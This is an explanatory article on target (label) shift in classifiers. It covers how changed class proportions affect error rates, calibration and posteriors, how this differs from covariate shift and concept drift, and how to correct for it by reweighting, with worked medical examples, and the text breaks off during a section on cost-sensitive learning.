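# Target shift: how a change in class proportions degrades a trained classifier

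## What target shift is

Target shift occurs when the proportions of the classes differ between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on, while the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. A classifier is a statistical model that sorts inputs into classes, such as X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Target shift is also called label shift, prior probability shift and, in medicine, prevalence shift. It matters because most guarantees about a classifier's accuracy assume that future data will resemble the training data, and class proportions can easily change.

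Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a classifier that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. A team trains it in August on the previous year's X-rays, each labelled with a physician's diagnosis. In that training set, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. For several months after the classifier goes into use, it flags roughly 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5% of the last week's patients. The classifier has not changed, so the X-rays as a group must differ from the earlier ones, probably because of an outbreak. It is unclear whether the classifier is still accurate and whether 5% is the real rate of pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the real rate is higher than 5%, since a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare should lean towards "healthy" when an X-ray is unclear.

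### The terms

The training X-rays come from the source distribution, p, and the January ones from the target distribution, q. ("Target" has two meanings here. In "target shift" it is the class to be predicted, and in "target distribution" it is the population on which the classifier is used.) The input is x and the class is y. The class proportions are p(y) and q(y), so p(ill) = 0.001 in the clinic's training data. Doctors call this number the prevalence and statisticians call it the prior. The class-conditional distribution, p(x|y), describes what inputs look like within one class, such as how often a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of people with pneumonia. The posterior, p(y|x), is the probability of the class given the input, which is what a doctor looking at an X-ray wants to know.

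Bayes' rule connects them:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

With two classes, Bayes' rule is easier to use in the form of odds. The odds of illness after seeing the input equal the odds beforehand, p(ill)/p(healthy), times the likelihood ratio, p(x|ill)/p(x|healthy). The likelihood ratio does not contain the class proportions. Alsulaimawi (2026) builds a method on this classical fact in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*.

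Lipton and colleagues consider the case where the only input is a cough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of patients with pneumonia cough and 5% of other patients do, so the likelihood ratio is 16. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a cough raises the odds from 1:999 to 16:999, which is a 1.6% chance. If 8% have pneumonia and the rate of coughing in each group stays the same, a coughing patient has a 58% chance of having it.

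Most classifiers output a score, often an estimate of the posterior, and answer "positive" when the score is above a decision threshold. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the scores are true posteriors, the best threshold is 0.5. A confusion matrix counts the cases with each combination of answer and true class. The counts below are again invented, but consistent with the clinic example. They assume 100,000 patients in each period and a real January pneumonia rate of 8%. "Healthy" means "without pneumonia".

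| | Ill, before | Healthy, before | Ill, January | Healthy, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 62 | 38 | 4,960 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 38 | 99,862 | 3,040 | 91,965 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 8,000 | 92,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the classifier flags, 62% in both periods. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, 99.96% in both. The class error rates are therefore 38% for the ill and 0.04% for the healthy. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who are ill, and it rises from 62% before the outbreak to 99% in January. Precision matched sensitivity before the outbreak because the number of patients flagged happened to equal the number who were ill.

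Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a score of 2%, about two in a hundred should turn out to be ill. This is a weak requirement, because a classifier that ignored the X-rays and gave every patient a score of 0.1% would have met it in August. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes several versions of calibration, including a much stricter "classwise" version that requires the predicted probability of a class to equal the true posterior at each input. Under either definition, calibration is relative to a population, so the constant score of 0.1% that was calibrated in August is badly wrong in January.

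### The exact definition

Any joint distribution of inputs and classes splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y). One can picture the split as a two-step draw: first pick a class according to its proportion, then pick an example from within that class. Target shift replaces the first factor and keeps the second:

q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y), where q(y) differs from p(y) for at least one class

The one side condition is that every class in the target must also occur in the source, so p(y) > 0 whenever q(y) > 0. If a class were missing from the source, there would be no p(x|y) to carry over for it, and calculating its importance weight q(y)/p(y), the factor by which the class has become more or less common, would mean dividing by zero. In the clinic, the weights are 80 for the ill and about 0.92 for the healthy. The reverse is not required, so a class in the source may be absent from the target.

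Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, describes the same idea in terms of mixtures. The source and target inputs are mixtures of the same class-conditional distributions in different proportions. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, give an example with a single numerical input, where one class forms a bell curve around −2 and the other a bell curve around 2. Each class supplies half the data in training, but in use the left class supplies 30% and the right class 70%. The position and width of each curve stay the same.

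Definitions of target shift vary on the minor point of whether p(y) and q(y) must differ. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) includes this requirement, as does the formula above. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, requires only that the class-conditional distributions be equal, which allows no change at all as a limiting case.

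In Tasche's version, "equal" means that, for each class, every measurable set of inputs has the same probability in source and target. In the X-ray example, each feature and each combination of features must be as common among ill patients in the target as in the source, and the same must hold for healthy patients. Lipton and colleagues call the assumption strong but reasonable in many practical situations, including medical diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms and a disease need not change its symptoms when it becomes more common. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning identifies it as the strongest requirement for estimating the new class proportions from unlabelled data.

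### Why the class error rates stay the same

The matching percentages in the clinic's table follow from the definition. Let f be a fixed classifier and ŷ = f(x) its answer. For any answer i and any class y,

q(ŷ = i | y) = the sum of q(x|y) over all inputs x with f(x) = i

= the sum of p(x|y) over the same inputs = p(ŷ = i | y).

The first line holds because the classifier takes only x as input, so its output depends on y only through x. The second line applies the definition of target shift, q(x|y) = p(x|y). For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral. Lipton and colleagues prove this result as the first lemma of their paper, and most methods for detecting or correcting target shift use it.

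The argument holds whether f returns an answer or a score. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) states the stronger version, that within each class a fixed scorer's scores have the same distribution in source and target. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same at whatever threshold the clinic uses. The paper is about prediction sets, where a classifier returns a list of classes that should contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. If the cut-off for each class comes from source examples of that class, the guarantee for each class still holds under target shift. In a controlled simulation with 10 and with 60 classes, coverage stayed near the nominal 90%, as expected. According to the paper, this does not guarantee coverage averaged over all classes.

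The change shows up in the overall error, which is the average of the class error rates weighted by the class proportions. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) uses this for two classes, where the error rates on positives and negatives are constants that one can measure on the source, and only the share of positives changes. In the clinic, as the share of ill patients rises from 0.1% to 8%, the overall error goes from 0.001 × 38% + 0.999 × 0.04%, or about 0.08%, to 0.08 × 38% + 0.92 × 0.04%, or about 3.1%. The classifier makes about forty times as many mistakes, even though its error rate on each kind of patient is the same as before. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable, because with eighty times as many ill patients, any classifier that misses some of the ill will miss more people.

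The lemma applies only to a fixed classifier. If someone retrains the classifier in December, the lemma can't be used to compare the new version with the old. It also doesn't apply to a model whose output for one patient depends on the other patients in the batch, because f is then no longer a function of x alone.

### Where such shifts come from

Moreno-Torres and colleagues trace most changes in data to one of two causes. Either conditions have changed over time or differ between places, or the training sample was unrepresentative from the start. Both can produce target shift.

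Seasons and epidemics are the clearest causes of a change in class proportions, as at the clinic in January. Moving a model to a new site has the same effect. *Class Probability Matching* gives the example of a diagnostic model trained on one hospital's data and used in another. In Alsulaimawi's example, the direction of the change is predictable. The model is trained on data from a referral hospital, where disease is common because other doctors send their difficult cases there, and is then used in primary care, where the same conditions are much rarer.

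If only the class proportions change when such a classifier moves to primary care, its specificity stays the same, by the lemma. Its precision drops, because the same small share of a much larger healthy group now produces most of the alarms. Alsulaimawi's claim that the classifier "will exhibit degraded specificity" in primary care cannot be right in this case. If a hospital did measure a fall in specificity after such a move, that would be evidence that something besides prevalence had changed, perhaps that the healthy patients of a referral hospital are unlike those of a family doctor.

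Developers can also create target shift themselves. Image classifiers are commonly trained on balanced datasets, but in real photographs some things appear far more often than others. Dive into Deep Learning gives the hypothetical example of a training set with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each. Balancing the classes can be deliberate. Lipton and colleagues recommend it when developers can choose training examples by class but don't know what the target proportions will be, because their correction method then works best across the possible proportions.

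Medical researchers sample by outcome because a random sample would contain hardly any sick people. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker open *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* with the example of a case-control study. Researchers recruit 50% patients with the disease (the cases) and 50% without it (the controls), take measurements, and train a model. The disease is therefore far more common in the training data than in the population. Saerens and colleagues state that this is purely target shift only if whoever picks the training examples does so by class alone, without regard to x.

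*TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tables of data, describes how to create target shift deliberately. Each class gets a random score, and each example gets a weight that depends only on the score of its class. Examples of the same class therefore have the same weight, so p(x|y) doesn't change. A single parameter controls how far the new class proportions are from the old. The paper sets it to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1 (this divergence is a standard measure of the distance between distributions). For two equally common classes, using natural logarithms, that changes the proportions from 50:50 to about 72:28.

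### Hard cases

Alsulaimawi puts genuine payments at more than a thousand for every fraudulent one. If that ratio holds in both the training data and the payments the classifier later sees, there is no target shift, because target shift is a difference between two distributions and imbalance is a property of one. People confuse them partly because the usual treatments for imbalance change the training set. Developers discard genuine payments or duplicate fraudulent ones until the classes are equal in size, so the trained classifier faces a very large target shift when it is used on payments with a ratio of a thousand to one. SMOTE, a popular treatment, also alters p(x|fraud) a little, because it creates new minority examples by interpolating between real ones.

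A new class falls outside the definition because it violates the side condition. Suppose the clinic's classifier chose between "bacterial pneumonia", "viral pneumonia" and "neither", and patients with a fungal lung infection began to arrive. If the clinic adds "fungal" as a fourth class, its source proportion is zero, and reweighting the old data cannot produce an example of it. If the clinic files those patients under "neither" instead, there is no new class, but the definition still fails because "neither" now contains a kind of X-ray it never held before.

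If next winter's pneumonia is milder and leaves fainter shadows, while the proportion of ill patients rises as before, the classifier will miss more of them than expected from its old sensitivity. Here p(x|ill) has changed along with p(ill), so the lemma no longer applies. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues put cases where both factors change into a leftover category, describing them as rarer than the others and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". Researchers have since made progress on a less severe version, relaxed label shift, in which the examples within each class change only a little.

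A class can also change because the mix of subtypes within it changes, even if each subtype looks the same as before. Suppose the class "pneumonia" covers bacterial and viral cases, which look different on X-rays, and the January outbreak is nearly all viral. The typical pneumonia X-ray then differs from August's. Splitting pneumonia into two classes makes the definition of target shift hold again, so whether a change counts as target shift depends partly on how finely the classes are divided. The same problem affects the class of people without pneumonia, though it gets less attention there. More of them have colds and flu in January, and if those illnesses show up in the input, the clinic is not a pure case of target shift either.

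Dive into Deep Learning describes a real startup that wasted a significant sum of money on a blood test because its controls were badly chosen. The test was for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it asked students on a university campus to give blood. It was sampling by outcome, as in a case-control study, but the students differed from healthy older men in age, hormone levels and diet, among other things. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly without learning anything about the disease. The textbook classifies the case as covariate shift. In terms of the definition above, p(x|healthy) was wrong from the beginning, and correcting the class proportions could not have fixed the test.

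### Names and origins

Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained that "inconsistent terminology is a disservice to the field". They found target shift also called "varying class distributions", "change in class distribution" and "shifting priors", and Tasche adds "global drift". The names vary because researchers in several disciplines encountered the problem separately.

Epidemiologists studied this kind of shift early, and Tasche dates work on estimating class proportions under it to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck, "if not earlier". In econometrics, Manski and Lerman showed in 1977 how to estimate a model of people's choices from a sample selected by those choices, as happens when researchers interview bus passengers on buses and drivers in car parks. By the 1990s, machine learning textbooks covered the case where the new proportions are already known, under the heading of changing base rates.

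In their 2002 paper, Saerens and colleagues addressed the harder case, where the proportions are unknown. The paper opens with the case-control study, but Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that the work began with labelling each pixel in satellite images by land cover. The shares of forest, field and town vary from one region to the next.

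The current names are more recent. Amos Storkey wrote about "prior probability shift" in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and others. Zhang and colleagues used the term "target shift" in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013). They distinguished it from conditional shift, where the class proportions stay the same and the class-conditional distributions change within limits, and from generalized target shift, where both change. Lipton and colleagues preferred "label shift" in 2018. Their method estimates the new proportions from a confusion matrix, and they learned only after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of it in 1966.

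## How target shift differs from covariate shift and concept drift

The joint distribution of inputs and classes also splits the other way round, as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). In this version of the two-step draw, one first picks an input and then a class for it. Covariate shift replaces the first factor and keeps the second:

q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x), where q(x) differs from p(x) for some inputs

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs (covariates) changes, but the probability of each class given an input stays the same. Concept drift, in the narrow sense, is a change over time in the relation between inputs and classes. The probability of each class given an input and the distribution of inputs within each class both change, while either the class proportions or the overall mix of inputs stays the same.

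| | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Target shift | Class-conditional distributions | Class proportions |
| Covariate shift | Posterior | Mix of inputs |
| Concept drift (narrow sense) | Class proportions or mix of inputs | Posterior and class-conditional distributions |

The last column lists only the change that defines each type. Target shift usually also changes the mix of inputs and the posterior, because both depend on the class proportions through Bayes' rule. A changed posterior therefore does not prove concept drift in the narrow sense.

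*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) notes that most research concerns target shift and covariate shift. One reason, which Tasche gives in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, is that each holds one conditional distribution fixed, so the new class proportions (for target shift) or the new mix of inputs (for covariate shift) are enough to work out the whole target distribution. Concept drift has no such constraint, and it is hard to prove much about it in general.

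### One rise in coughing, three explanations

Suppose 10% of the people in a town have an illness, and 80% of ill people and 20% of well people cough. Then 8% of the town is ill and coughing, and 18% is well and coughing. In total, 26% of the town coughs, and 8/26, or 31%, of the people who cough are ill. Some months later, 44% of the town coughs, and nobody has yet tested anyone for the illness.

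If this is target shift, ill and well people still cough at their old rates, and only the share of people who are ill has changed. That share, π, must satisfy 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.44, so π = 40%. Then 32% of the whole town is ill and coughing, and 32/44, or 73%, of the coughers are ill.

Under covariate shift, 31% of coughers and 2.7% of non-coughers are ill, as before, so the share of ill people is 0.44 × 31% + 0.56 × 2.7%, or about 15%. This would be an odd situation, because coughing would have to cause the illness, perhaps by straining the airways, and something like dusty air would have to make more people cough.

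Concept drift could also explain the 44% figure. Suppose smoke from a forest fire makes 40% of well people cough, while 10% of people are still ill and 80% of them still cough. Then the share of people who cough is again 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%, but only 18% of coughers are ill.

| | Before | Target shift | Covariate shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who cough | 26% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
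| People who are ill | 10% | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| Ill people who cough | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Well people who cough | 20% | 20% | 36% | 40% |
| Coughers who are ill | 31% | 73% | 31% | 18% |
| Non-coughers who are ill | 3% | 14% | 3% | 4% |

### What unlabelled data can settle

Counting more coughs would not help the town choose between these columns, since all three predict the same count. Without further assumptions, 44% coughing is compatible with any share of ill people from none to all. An unchanged cough rate would not rule out a shift either. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that the inputs can look identical in source and target while their classes are arbitrarily different.

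Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) generalized this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Someone who knows exactly the source distribution, including labels, and the target's input distribution can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if their assumptions about the shift allow only one target posterior, q(y|x).

Anyone who has the posterior can average it over the inputs to get a classifier's accuracy. If two different posteriors fit everything known, though, the known facts don't determine the accuracy of every classifier. For example, a classifier that answers "ill" exactly where posterior A gives a higher probability of illness than posterior B does is more accurate if A is true than if B is true. In the town, the rule "everyone who coughs is ill" was wrong for 20% of people before the change. Now it is wrong for 20%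 under target shift, 32% under covariate shift and 38% in the smoke.

Assuming either target shift or covariate shift is normally enough to determine a single posterior. For covariate shift, every target input must also occur in the source. For target shift, the classes must differ enough in their inputs. If ill and well people coughed equally often, we couldn't estimate the number of ill people from the cough rate.

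Garg and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two assumptions with two equally wide bell curves, one for each class, mixed in different proportions in source and target. They derive a classifier's target error under each assumption and state that the two errors differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the errors are equal if the source classes are equally common and the classifier's cut-off is halfway between the curves. At any other cut-off the errors differ, which is enough to support their conclusion that no single method of estimating accuracy can be right in both cases.

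Unlabelled data can still rule out target shift in some cases. Suppose 20% of healthy people and 80% of ill people coughed in the source data. Target shift could not explain a town where 90% of people cough, because any mix of the two groups would give a rate between 20% and 80%. More generally, target shift can only produce mixtures of the old class-conditional distributions, whereas covariate shift can produce any mix of the inputs that occur in the source. Unlabelled data within the range of the source inputs therefore cannot rule out covariate shift, even when it looks like a mixture of the old classes.

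*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a practical test based on this kind of reasoning. The program first checks whether new medical images differ from a reference set. If they do, it estimates the new class proportions assuming target shift, resamples the reference images to match, and compares image features again. If the difference disappears, the program reports target shift. If the difference persists, it reports covariate shift, or both when the resampling has removed a difference in the classifier's outputs.

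The researchers simulated shifts in chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. The program correctly identified target shift in 85% of trials with 500 new images and in 95% with 1,000. This does not contradict Garg and colleagues, because the method has an assumption built in: that a covariate shift will leave traces in the images that a change in class proportions would not. That was true of the simulated covariate shifts, which altered the mix of scanners, the share of women or the mix of source datasets. It would not be true of the coughing town. (The paper's formal definition of target shift wrongly holds the posterior fixed, but the method itself resamples by class, as it should.)

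A few labels would help the town far more. If a doctor tested 20 randomly chosen coughers, about 15 would be ill under target shift, 6 under covariate shift and 4 under concept drift caused by the smoke. This sample would be enough to recognise target shift, but distinguishing covariate shift from concept drift would take a larger one.

### The argument from cause and effect

Without labels, one has to choose an assumption on other grounds. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) proposed using knowledge of what causes what.

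The argument starts with a cause and an effect, under the assumption that no hidden third factor influences both. The effect depends on the cause and on some independent noise. The mechanism is the distribution of the effect given the cause. If illness causes coughing, the mechanism consists of the two rates of coughing, 80% among ill people and 20% among healthy people.

They then assume that the mechanism is independent of how common the cause is. A doctor can't work out how often illness makes people cough from the number of people who are ill, and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their own example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin the RNA copied from genes. Genomes vary from species to species, but the splicing machinery has plausibly stayed much the same.

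In the backward direction, the share of people who cough and the chance that a cougher is ill lack this independence, because both depend on the number of ill people and on the mechanism. When illness spreads, both rise.

The kind of shift to expect depends on whether a classifier's input is the cause or the effect of the class. If the input causes the class, the mechanism is the posterior p(y|x). A change in the inputs is then no reason to expect the posterior to change, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues call this case causal prediction. In anticausal prediction, the class causes the input, so the mechanism is p(x|y), and a change in the class proportions should not affect it, as in target shift. Their example is handwritten digit recognition, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. If 7s become more common, people will presumably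 still write them the same way.

In the town, illness causes coughing, so this argument makes the covariate shift column implausible. It does not rule out the smoke, because its premise is that the number of ill people and the rates of coughing seldom change together, and the smoke changed only the rates. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that when the inputs of an anticausal classifier change, one still has to decide whether the class proportions or the class-conditional distributions changed. They offer only "some rough ideas" for doing so, in the special case where the effect is a function of the cause plus noise.

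Their paper provides evidence about the independence premise, not about shift itself. If the premise is true, extra unlabelled inputs should not improve a model that predicts effects from causes, because p(x) then carries no information about p(y|x). Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed published results on 31 datasets where the task was to predict a number. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven datasets where the outcome caused some of the inputs. It usually made little difference in the nine where the inputs caused the outcome. This is mild support for the premise, because the groups are small and the researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement.

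### Mixed and unclear causes

The direction of causation can depend on who supplied the labels. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If the label for a photograph of a skin lesion is a biopsy result, editing the photograph would not have changed it, since the laboratory examined tissue. The disease causes the image, so the task is anticausal. If the label is a dermatologist's visual verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", editing could have changed it, so the task is causal. Labels extracted from radiology reports are hard to classify this way, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

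This test is somewhat hard to apply to the pneumonia classifier of Lipton and colleagues, because its labels are physicians' diagnoses, not the disease itself. Suppose the physicians diagnose only from X-rays and don't change their standards during the outbreak. Lungs with pneumonia look the same as in August, so this is target shift with respect to the disease. But any given X-ray also gets the same diagnosis it would have got in August, so it is covariate shift with respect to the recorded diagnosis. If physicians who have heard about the outbreak start to diagnose pneumonia from fainter shadows, the relation between X-ray and label changes too.

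*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives predicting labels from medical images as its example of a causal task, and restricts covariate shift to such tasks. The biopsy case shows that this is too sweeping. The restriction is also unnecessary, because data selection can produce either shift whatever the causal direction. Selecting examples by class alone, as in a case-control study, creates target shift. Castro and colleagues explain that selecting purely by what the image looks like keeps p(y|x) fixed and so creates covariate shift. The causal argument is useful for understanding changes in the world, but much less so for changes introduced when a dataset is assembled.

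Many classifiers use both causes and effects of the class as inputs. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) finds that when only the distribution of the causes changes, the class posterior given all the inputs stays fixed. This change is therefore covariate shift, even though some of the inputs are effects.

The same change in a population can be covariate shift or target shift, depending on which inputs the developers chose. Adding age to the cough example shows this. Suppose 55% of old people and 5% of young people are ill, and age affects coughing only through illness. If the share of old people rises from 10% to 70%, the share of ill people rises from 10% to 40%, and the share of coughers from 26% to 44%. For a classifier that uses both age and cough, this is covariate shift, because the chance that a person with a cough is ill stays at 83% for the old and 17% for the young. For a classifier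 that uses only the cough, it is target shift, and the chance that a person with a cough is ill rises from 31% to 73%.

Tasche proves that discarding or simplifying inputs always preserves target shift but can destroy covariate shift, because the posterior given the remaining inputs may change. Methods for target shift can therefore work from a classifier's predictions alone, an approach that generally fails under covariate shift.

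The choice of correction is also less clear when some inputs cause the outcome and others are its effects. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (2020) compares a method that looks for features with the same distribution in source and target against simpler baselines, such as using only the causal inputs. The feature-matching method does worse than the baselines when the inputs cause the outcome and can do better when they are its effects. When both kinds of input are present, the paper finds that neither approach is clearly better in general.

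Neither target shift nor covariate shift describes the result when a hidden common cause changes both the class proportions and the features within a class. For example, cold weather may make more people ill and also make more well people cough. The number of ill people and the rate of coughing among well people then change together, which the independence premise gives no reason to expect.

Medical papers, among them *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), commonly list a change of scanner as covariate shift, but not every such change fits the definition. It fits if a hospital already has two scanners, starts to use one of them more, and the machine can be identified from the image, because each image then has the same posterior as before. A change to a new scanner often doesn't fit, because the same grey patch may indicate disease on one machine and nothing on another. Castro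 and colleagues put such changes in a separate category, "acquisition shift", which can occur in both causal and anticausal tasks.

### When the input settles the class

Suppose that everyone with an illness has a visible rash and nobody else does. If the share of ill people rises from 10% to 40%, the probability of a rash is still 100% among the ill and zero among the well, so this is target shift. It is also covariate shift, because the probability of illness is still 100% for people with the rash and zero for people without it. According to Tasche, when the inputs determine the class, every target distribution in which they still determine it is related to the source by covariate shift.

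With two classes, both present in source and target, target shift and covariate shift can coincide only if the input determines the class. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, if the prior odds change and the likelihood ratio does not, the posterior odds must change too, unless they are zero or infinite.

The converse does not hold, even when the input determines the class. Suppose the illness causes either a red or a blue rash, and the blue one becomes more common among the ill. The posterior stays the same but p(x|ill) changes, so this is covariate shift without target shift.

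Real tasks often come close to the borderline case. If 99% of ill people and 1% of well people coughed, a rise in illness from 10% to 40% would raise the chance that a cougher is ill from 92% to 99%, compared with 31% to 73% in the original example. The choice between the two assumptions matters less when the inputs separate the classes better.

### The meanings of "concept drift"

In its broadest sense, concept drift is any change over time that makes a model out of date. Writers on the subject trace one influential list of such changes to Kelly, Hand and Adams (1999), in *The Impact of Changing Populations on Classifier Performance*: the class proportions, the class-conditional distributions or the posterior may change. Target shift counts as concept drift because the list includes changes in the class proportions. The three kinds of change can overlap, as in the coughing town, where a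 change in the class proportions alone also changed the posterior. Hofer, Krempl and colleagues (2023), who work on credit scoring, also refer to Kelly and colleagues in *Models for Drift Adaptive Scoring*, but they use the term "population drift" and include changes in the mix of inputs.

Other authors reserve the term for a changed posterior. Researchers who study data streams often distinguish "real" drift, where p(y|x) changes, from "virtual" drift, where only p(x) does. Under this distinction, covariate shift is virtual, and target shift is real except in the borderline case above. The word "real" can mislead, since the illness itself behaves as it did before under target shift.

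*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) divides every change into a shift in the inputs and a shift in the class given the input, which it calls "concept shift". Target shift normally contributes to both.

Chen and Xia also show that the usual measure of concept shift fails when source and target inputs don't fully overlap. It averages the difference between the old and new posteriors over the inputs. But if an input never occurs in the source, its old posterior could be anything, which makes the average arbitrary too. This may well happen with images from a new scanner. To fix this, Chen and Xia match target inputs to nearby source inputs and compare the posteriors of each pair.

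The narrow sense in the table above is closest to the "concept shift" of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who put target shift in a separate category. Castro and colleagues use the more specific term "annotation shift" when the same image would get a different label, for instance because two hospitals use different grading scales.

The choice of term matters in practice because the remedies differ. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for annotation shift other than recalibrating the labels or labelling some data again. For target shift with known class proportions, reweighting the old data is enough. A hospital that receives an alert for "concept drift" in the broad sense can't tell from it which remedy it needs.

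### Correcting for the wrong shift

The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that the weighted training data have the same mix of inputs as the target, and then retrains the classifier. Under true covariate shift this can help even though the posterior has not changed. A model too simple to fit the posterior everywhere will fit it best where the training data were dense, and the weighting improves the fit for inputs that are common in the target.

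Suppose the town applies this correction when the illness has spread to 40% of people. Coughers get a weight of 44/26, about 1.7, and non-coughers a weight of 56/74, about 0.76. The ill coughers in the training data grow from 8% to 13.5% of the total, and the well coughers from 18% to 30.5%. Both groups grow by the same factor, so the retrained classifier still gives a cougher a 31% chance of being ill, while the true chance is 73%. More data cannot fix this, because weights that depend only on the input never change the ratio of ill to well people who share that input.

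The correction for target shift instead weights people by class. Ill people get a weight of 40/10 = 4 and well people get 60/90, about 0.67. This raises the ill coughers to 32% of the total and lowers the well coughers to 12%, so the share of coughers who are ill is 32/44, the correct 73%.

In a town of 1,000 people, 440 would be coughing. The covariate-shift correction predicts that 135 of them are ill, when 320 are. It estimates about 150 ill people in the whole town, when there are 400. Lipton and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind when they warned against assuming covariate shift in an epidemic if the only input is whether a person has a cough.

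The opposite mistake is just as large. If the covariate shift column is the true one but the town corrects for target shift, it expects 320 ill coughers and finds 135. In the smoke case it would find only 80. In both cases the town would have done better to keep its old estimate of 31%. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting medical classifiers for target shift when the cause is covariate shift "may drastically degrade model calibration and clinical metrics".

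## Why an unchanged classifier makes worse decisions

If only the class proportions change, Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the mistake in an unchanged classifier's probabilities. The odds of illness given an input are, in the source and in the target,

p(ill|x)/p(healthy|x) = likelihood ratio × p(ill)/p(healthy)

q(ill|x)/q(healthy|x) = likelihood ratio × q(ill)/q(healthy)

The likelihood ratio is the same in both lines, since target shift leaves the class-conditional distributions alone. Dividing the second line by the first removes it:

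correct odds = old odds × [q(ill)/q(healthy)] ÷ [p(ill)/p(healthy)]

The multiplier does not contain x, so every patient's odds are wrong by the same factor. At the pneumonia clinic, where the share of ill patients went from 0.1% to an assumed 8%, the factor is (8/92) ÷ (1/999), or about 87. A patient with a score of 2% has old odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying by 87 gives correct odds of about 1.8 to 1, which is a 64% chance of pneumonia.

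The classifier's log-odds are too low by the same amount for every patient, ln 87 or about 4.5, but the error in the probability varies a lot. A score of 99% should be 99.99%, which hardly matters, whereas the patient at 2% should probably be getting treatment. Collecting more X-rays from the source would not help, because even a classifier that is perfect for the source makes this mistake.

For the correction to work, scores only need to be calibrated on the source patients, so that, for example, 2% of those with a score of 2% were ill. A score need not be the true posterior at each input, because Bayes' rule also applies when one knows only a patient's score. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) write the correction in this form in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. The correction turns the constant score of 0.1% into a constant score of 8%, which is again calibrated but still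 doesn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

With more than two classes, one multiplies the old posterior of each class by its importance weight, w(y) = q(y)/p(y), and rescales so that the results sum to one:

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / [the sum of w(k) p(k|x) over all classes k]

Suppose the source contains 10% bacterial pneumonia, 10% viral pneumonia and 80% neither, and the target contains 10%, 40% and 50%. The weights are 1, 4 and 0.625. An X-ray with posteriors of 50%, 30% and 20% in the source has posteriors of 27%, 66% and 7% in the target. The probability of bacterial pneumonia nearly halves, even though bacterial pneumonia is as common as before, because viral pneumonia has become more common.

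*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) obtains this formula as a special case of a more general one with an extra factor for changes within each class. Davis (2020), in *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors*, recovers the likelihoods as an eigenvector of a matrix and then applies Bayes' rule with the new proportions. The same likelihoods can be found more simply, up to a common factor, by dividing each old posterior by the old class proportion.

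### Changed proportions and changed costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class correction as a theorem about base rates, meaning the share of positives in a population. If p is the correct probability at base rate b, the correct probability at base rate b′ is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

This is the odds formula rearranged. Elkan pointed out that it relaxes one of the most basic assumptions in machine learning, that training and test data come from the same population.

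He needed the theorem for a different problem, in which the two kinds of mistake have different costs. If a correct answer costs nothing, the best rule is to answer "positive" when the posterior odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the rule is to answer "positive" when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (share of negatives / share of positives)

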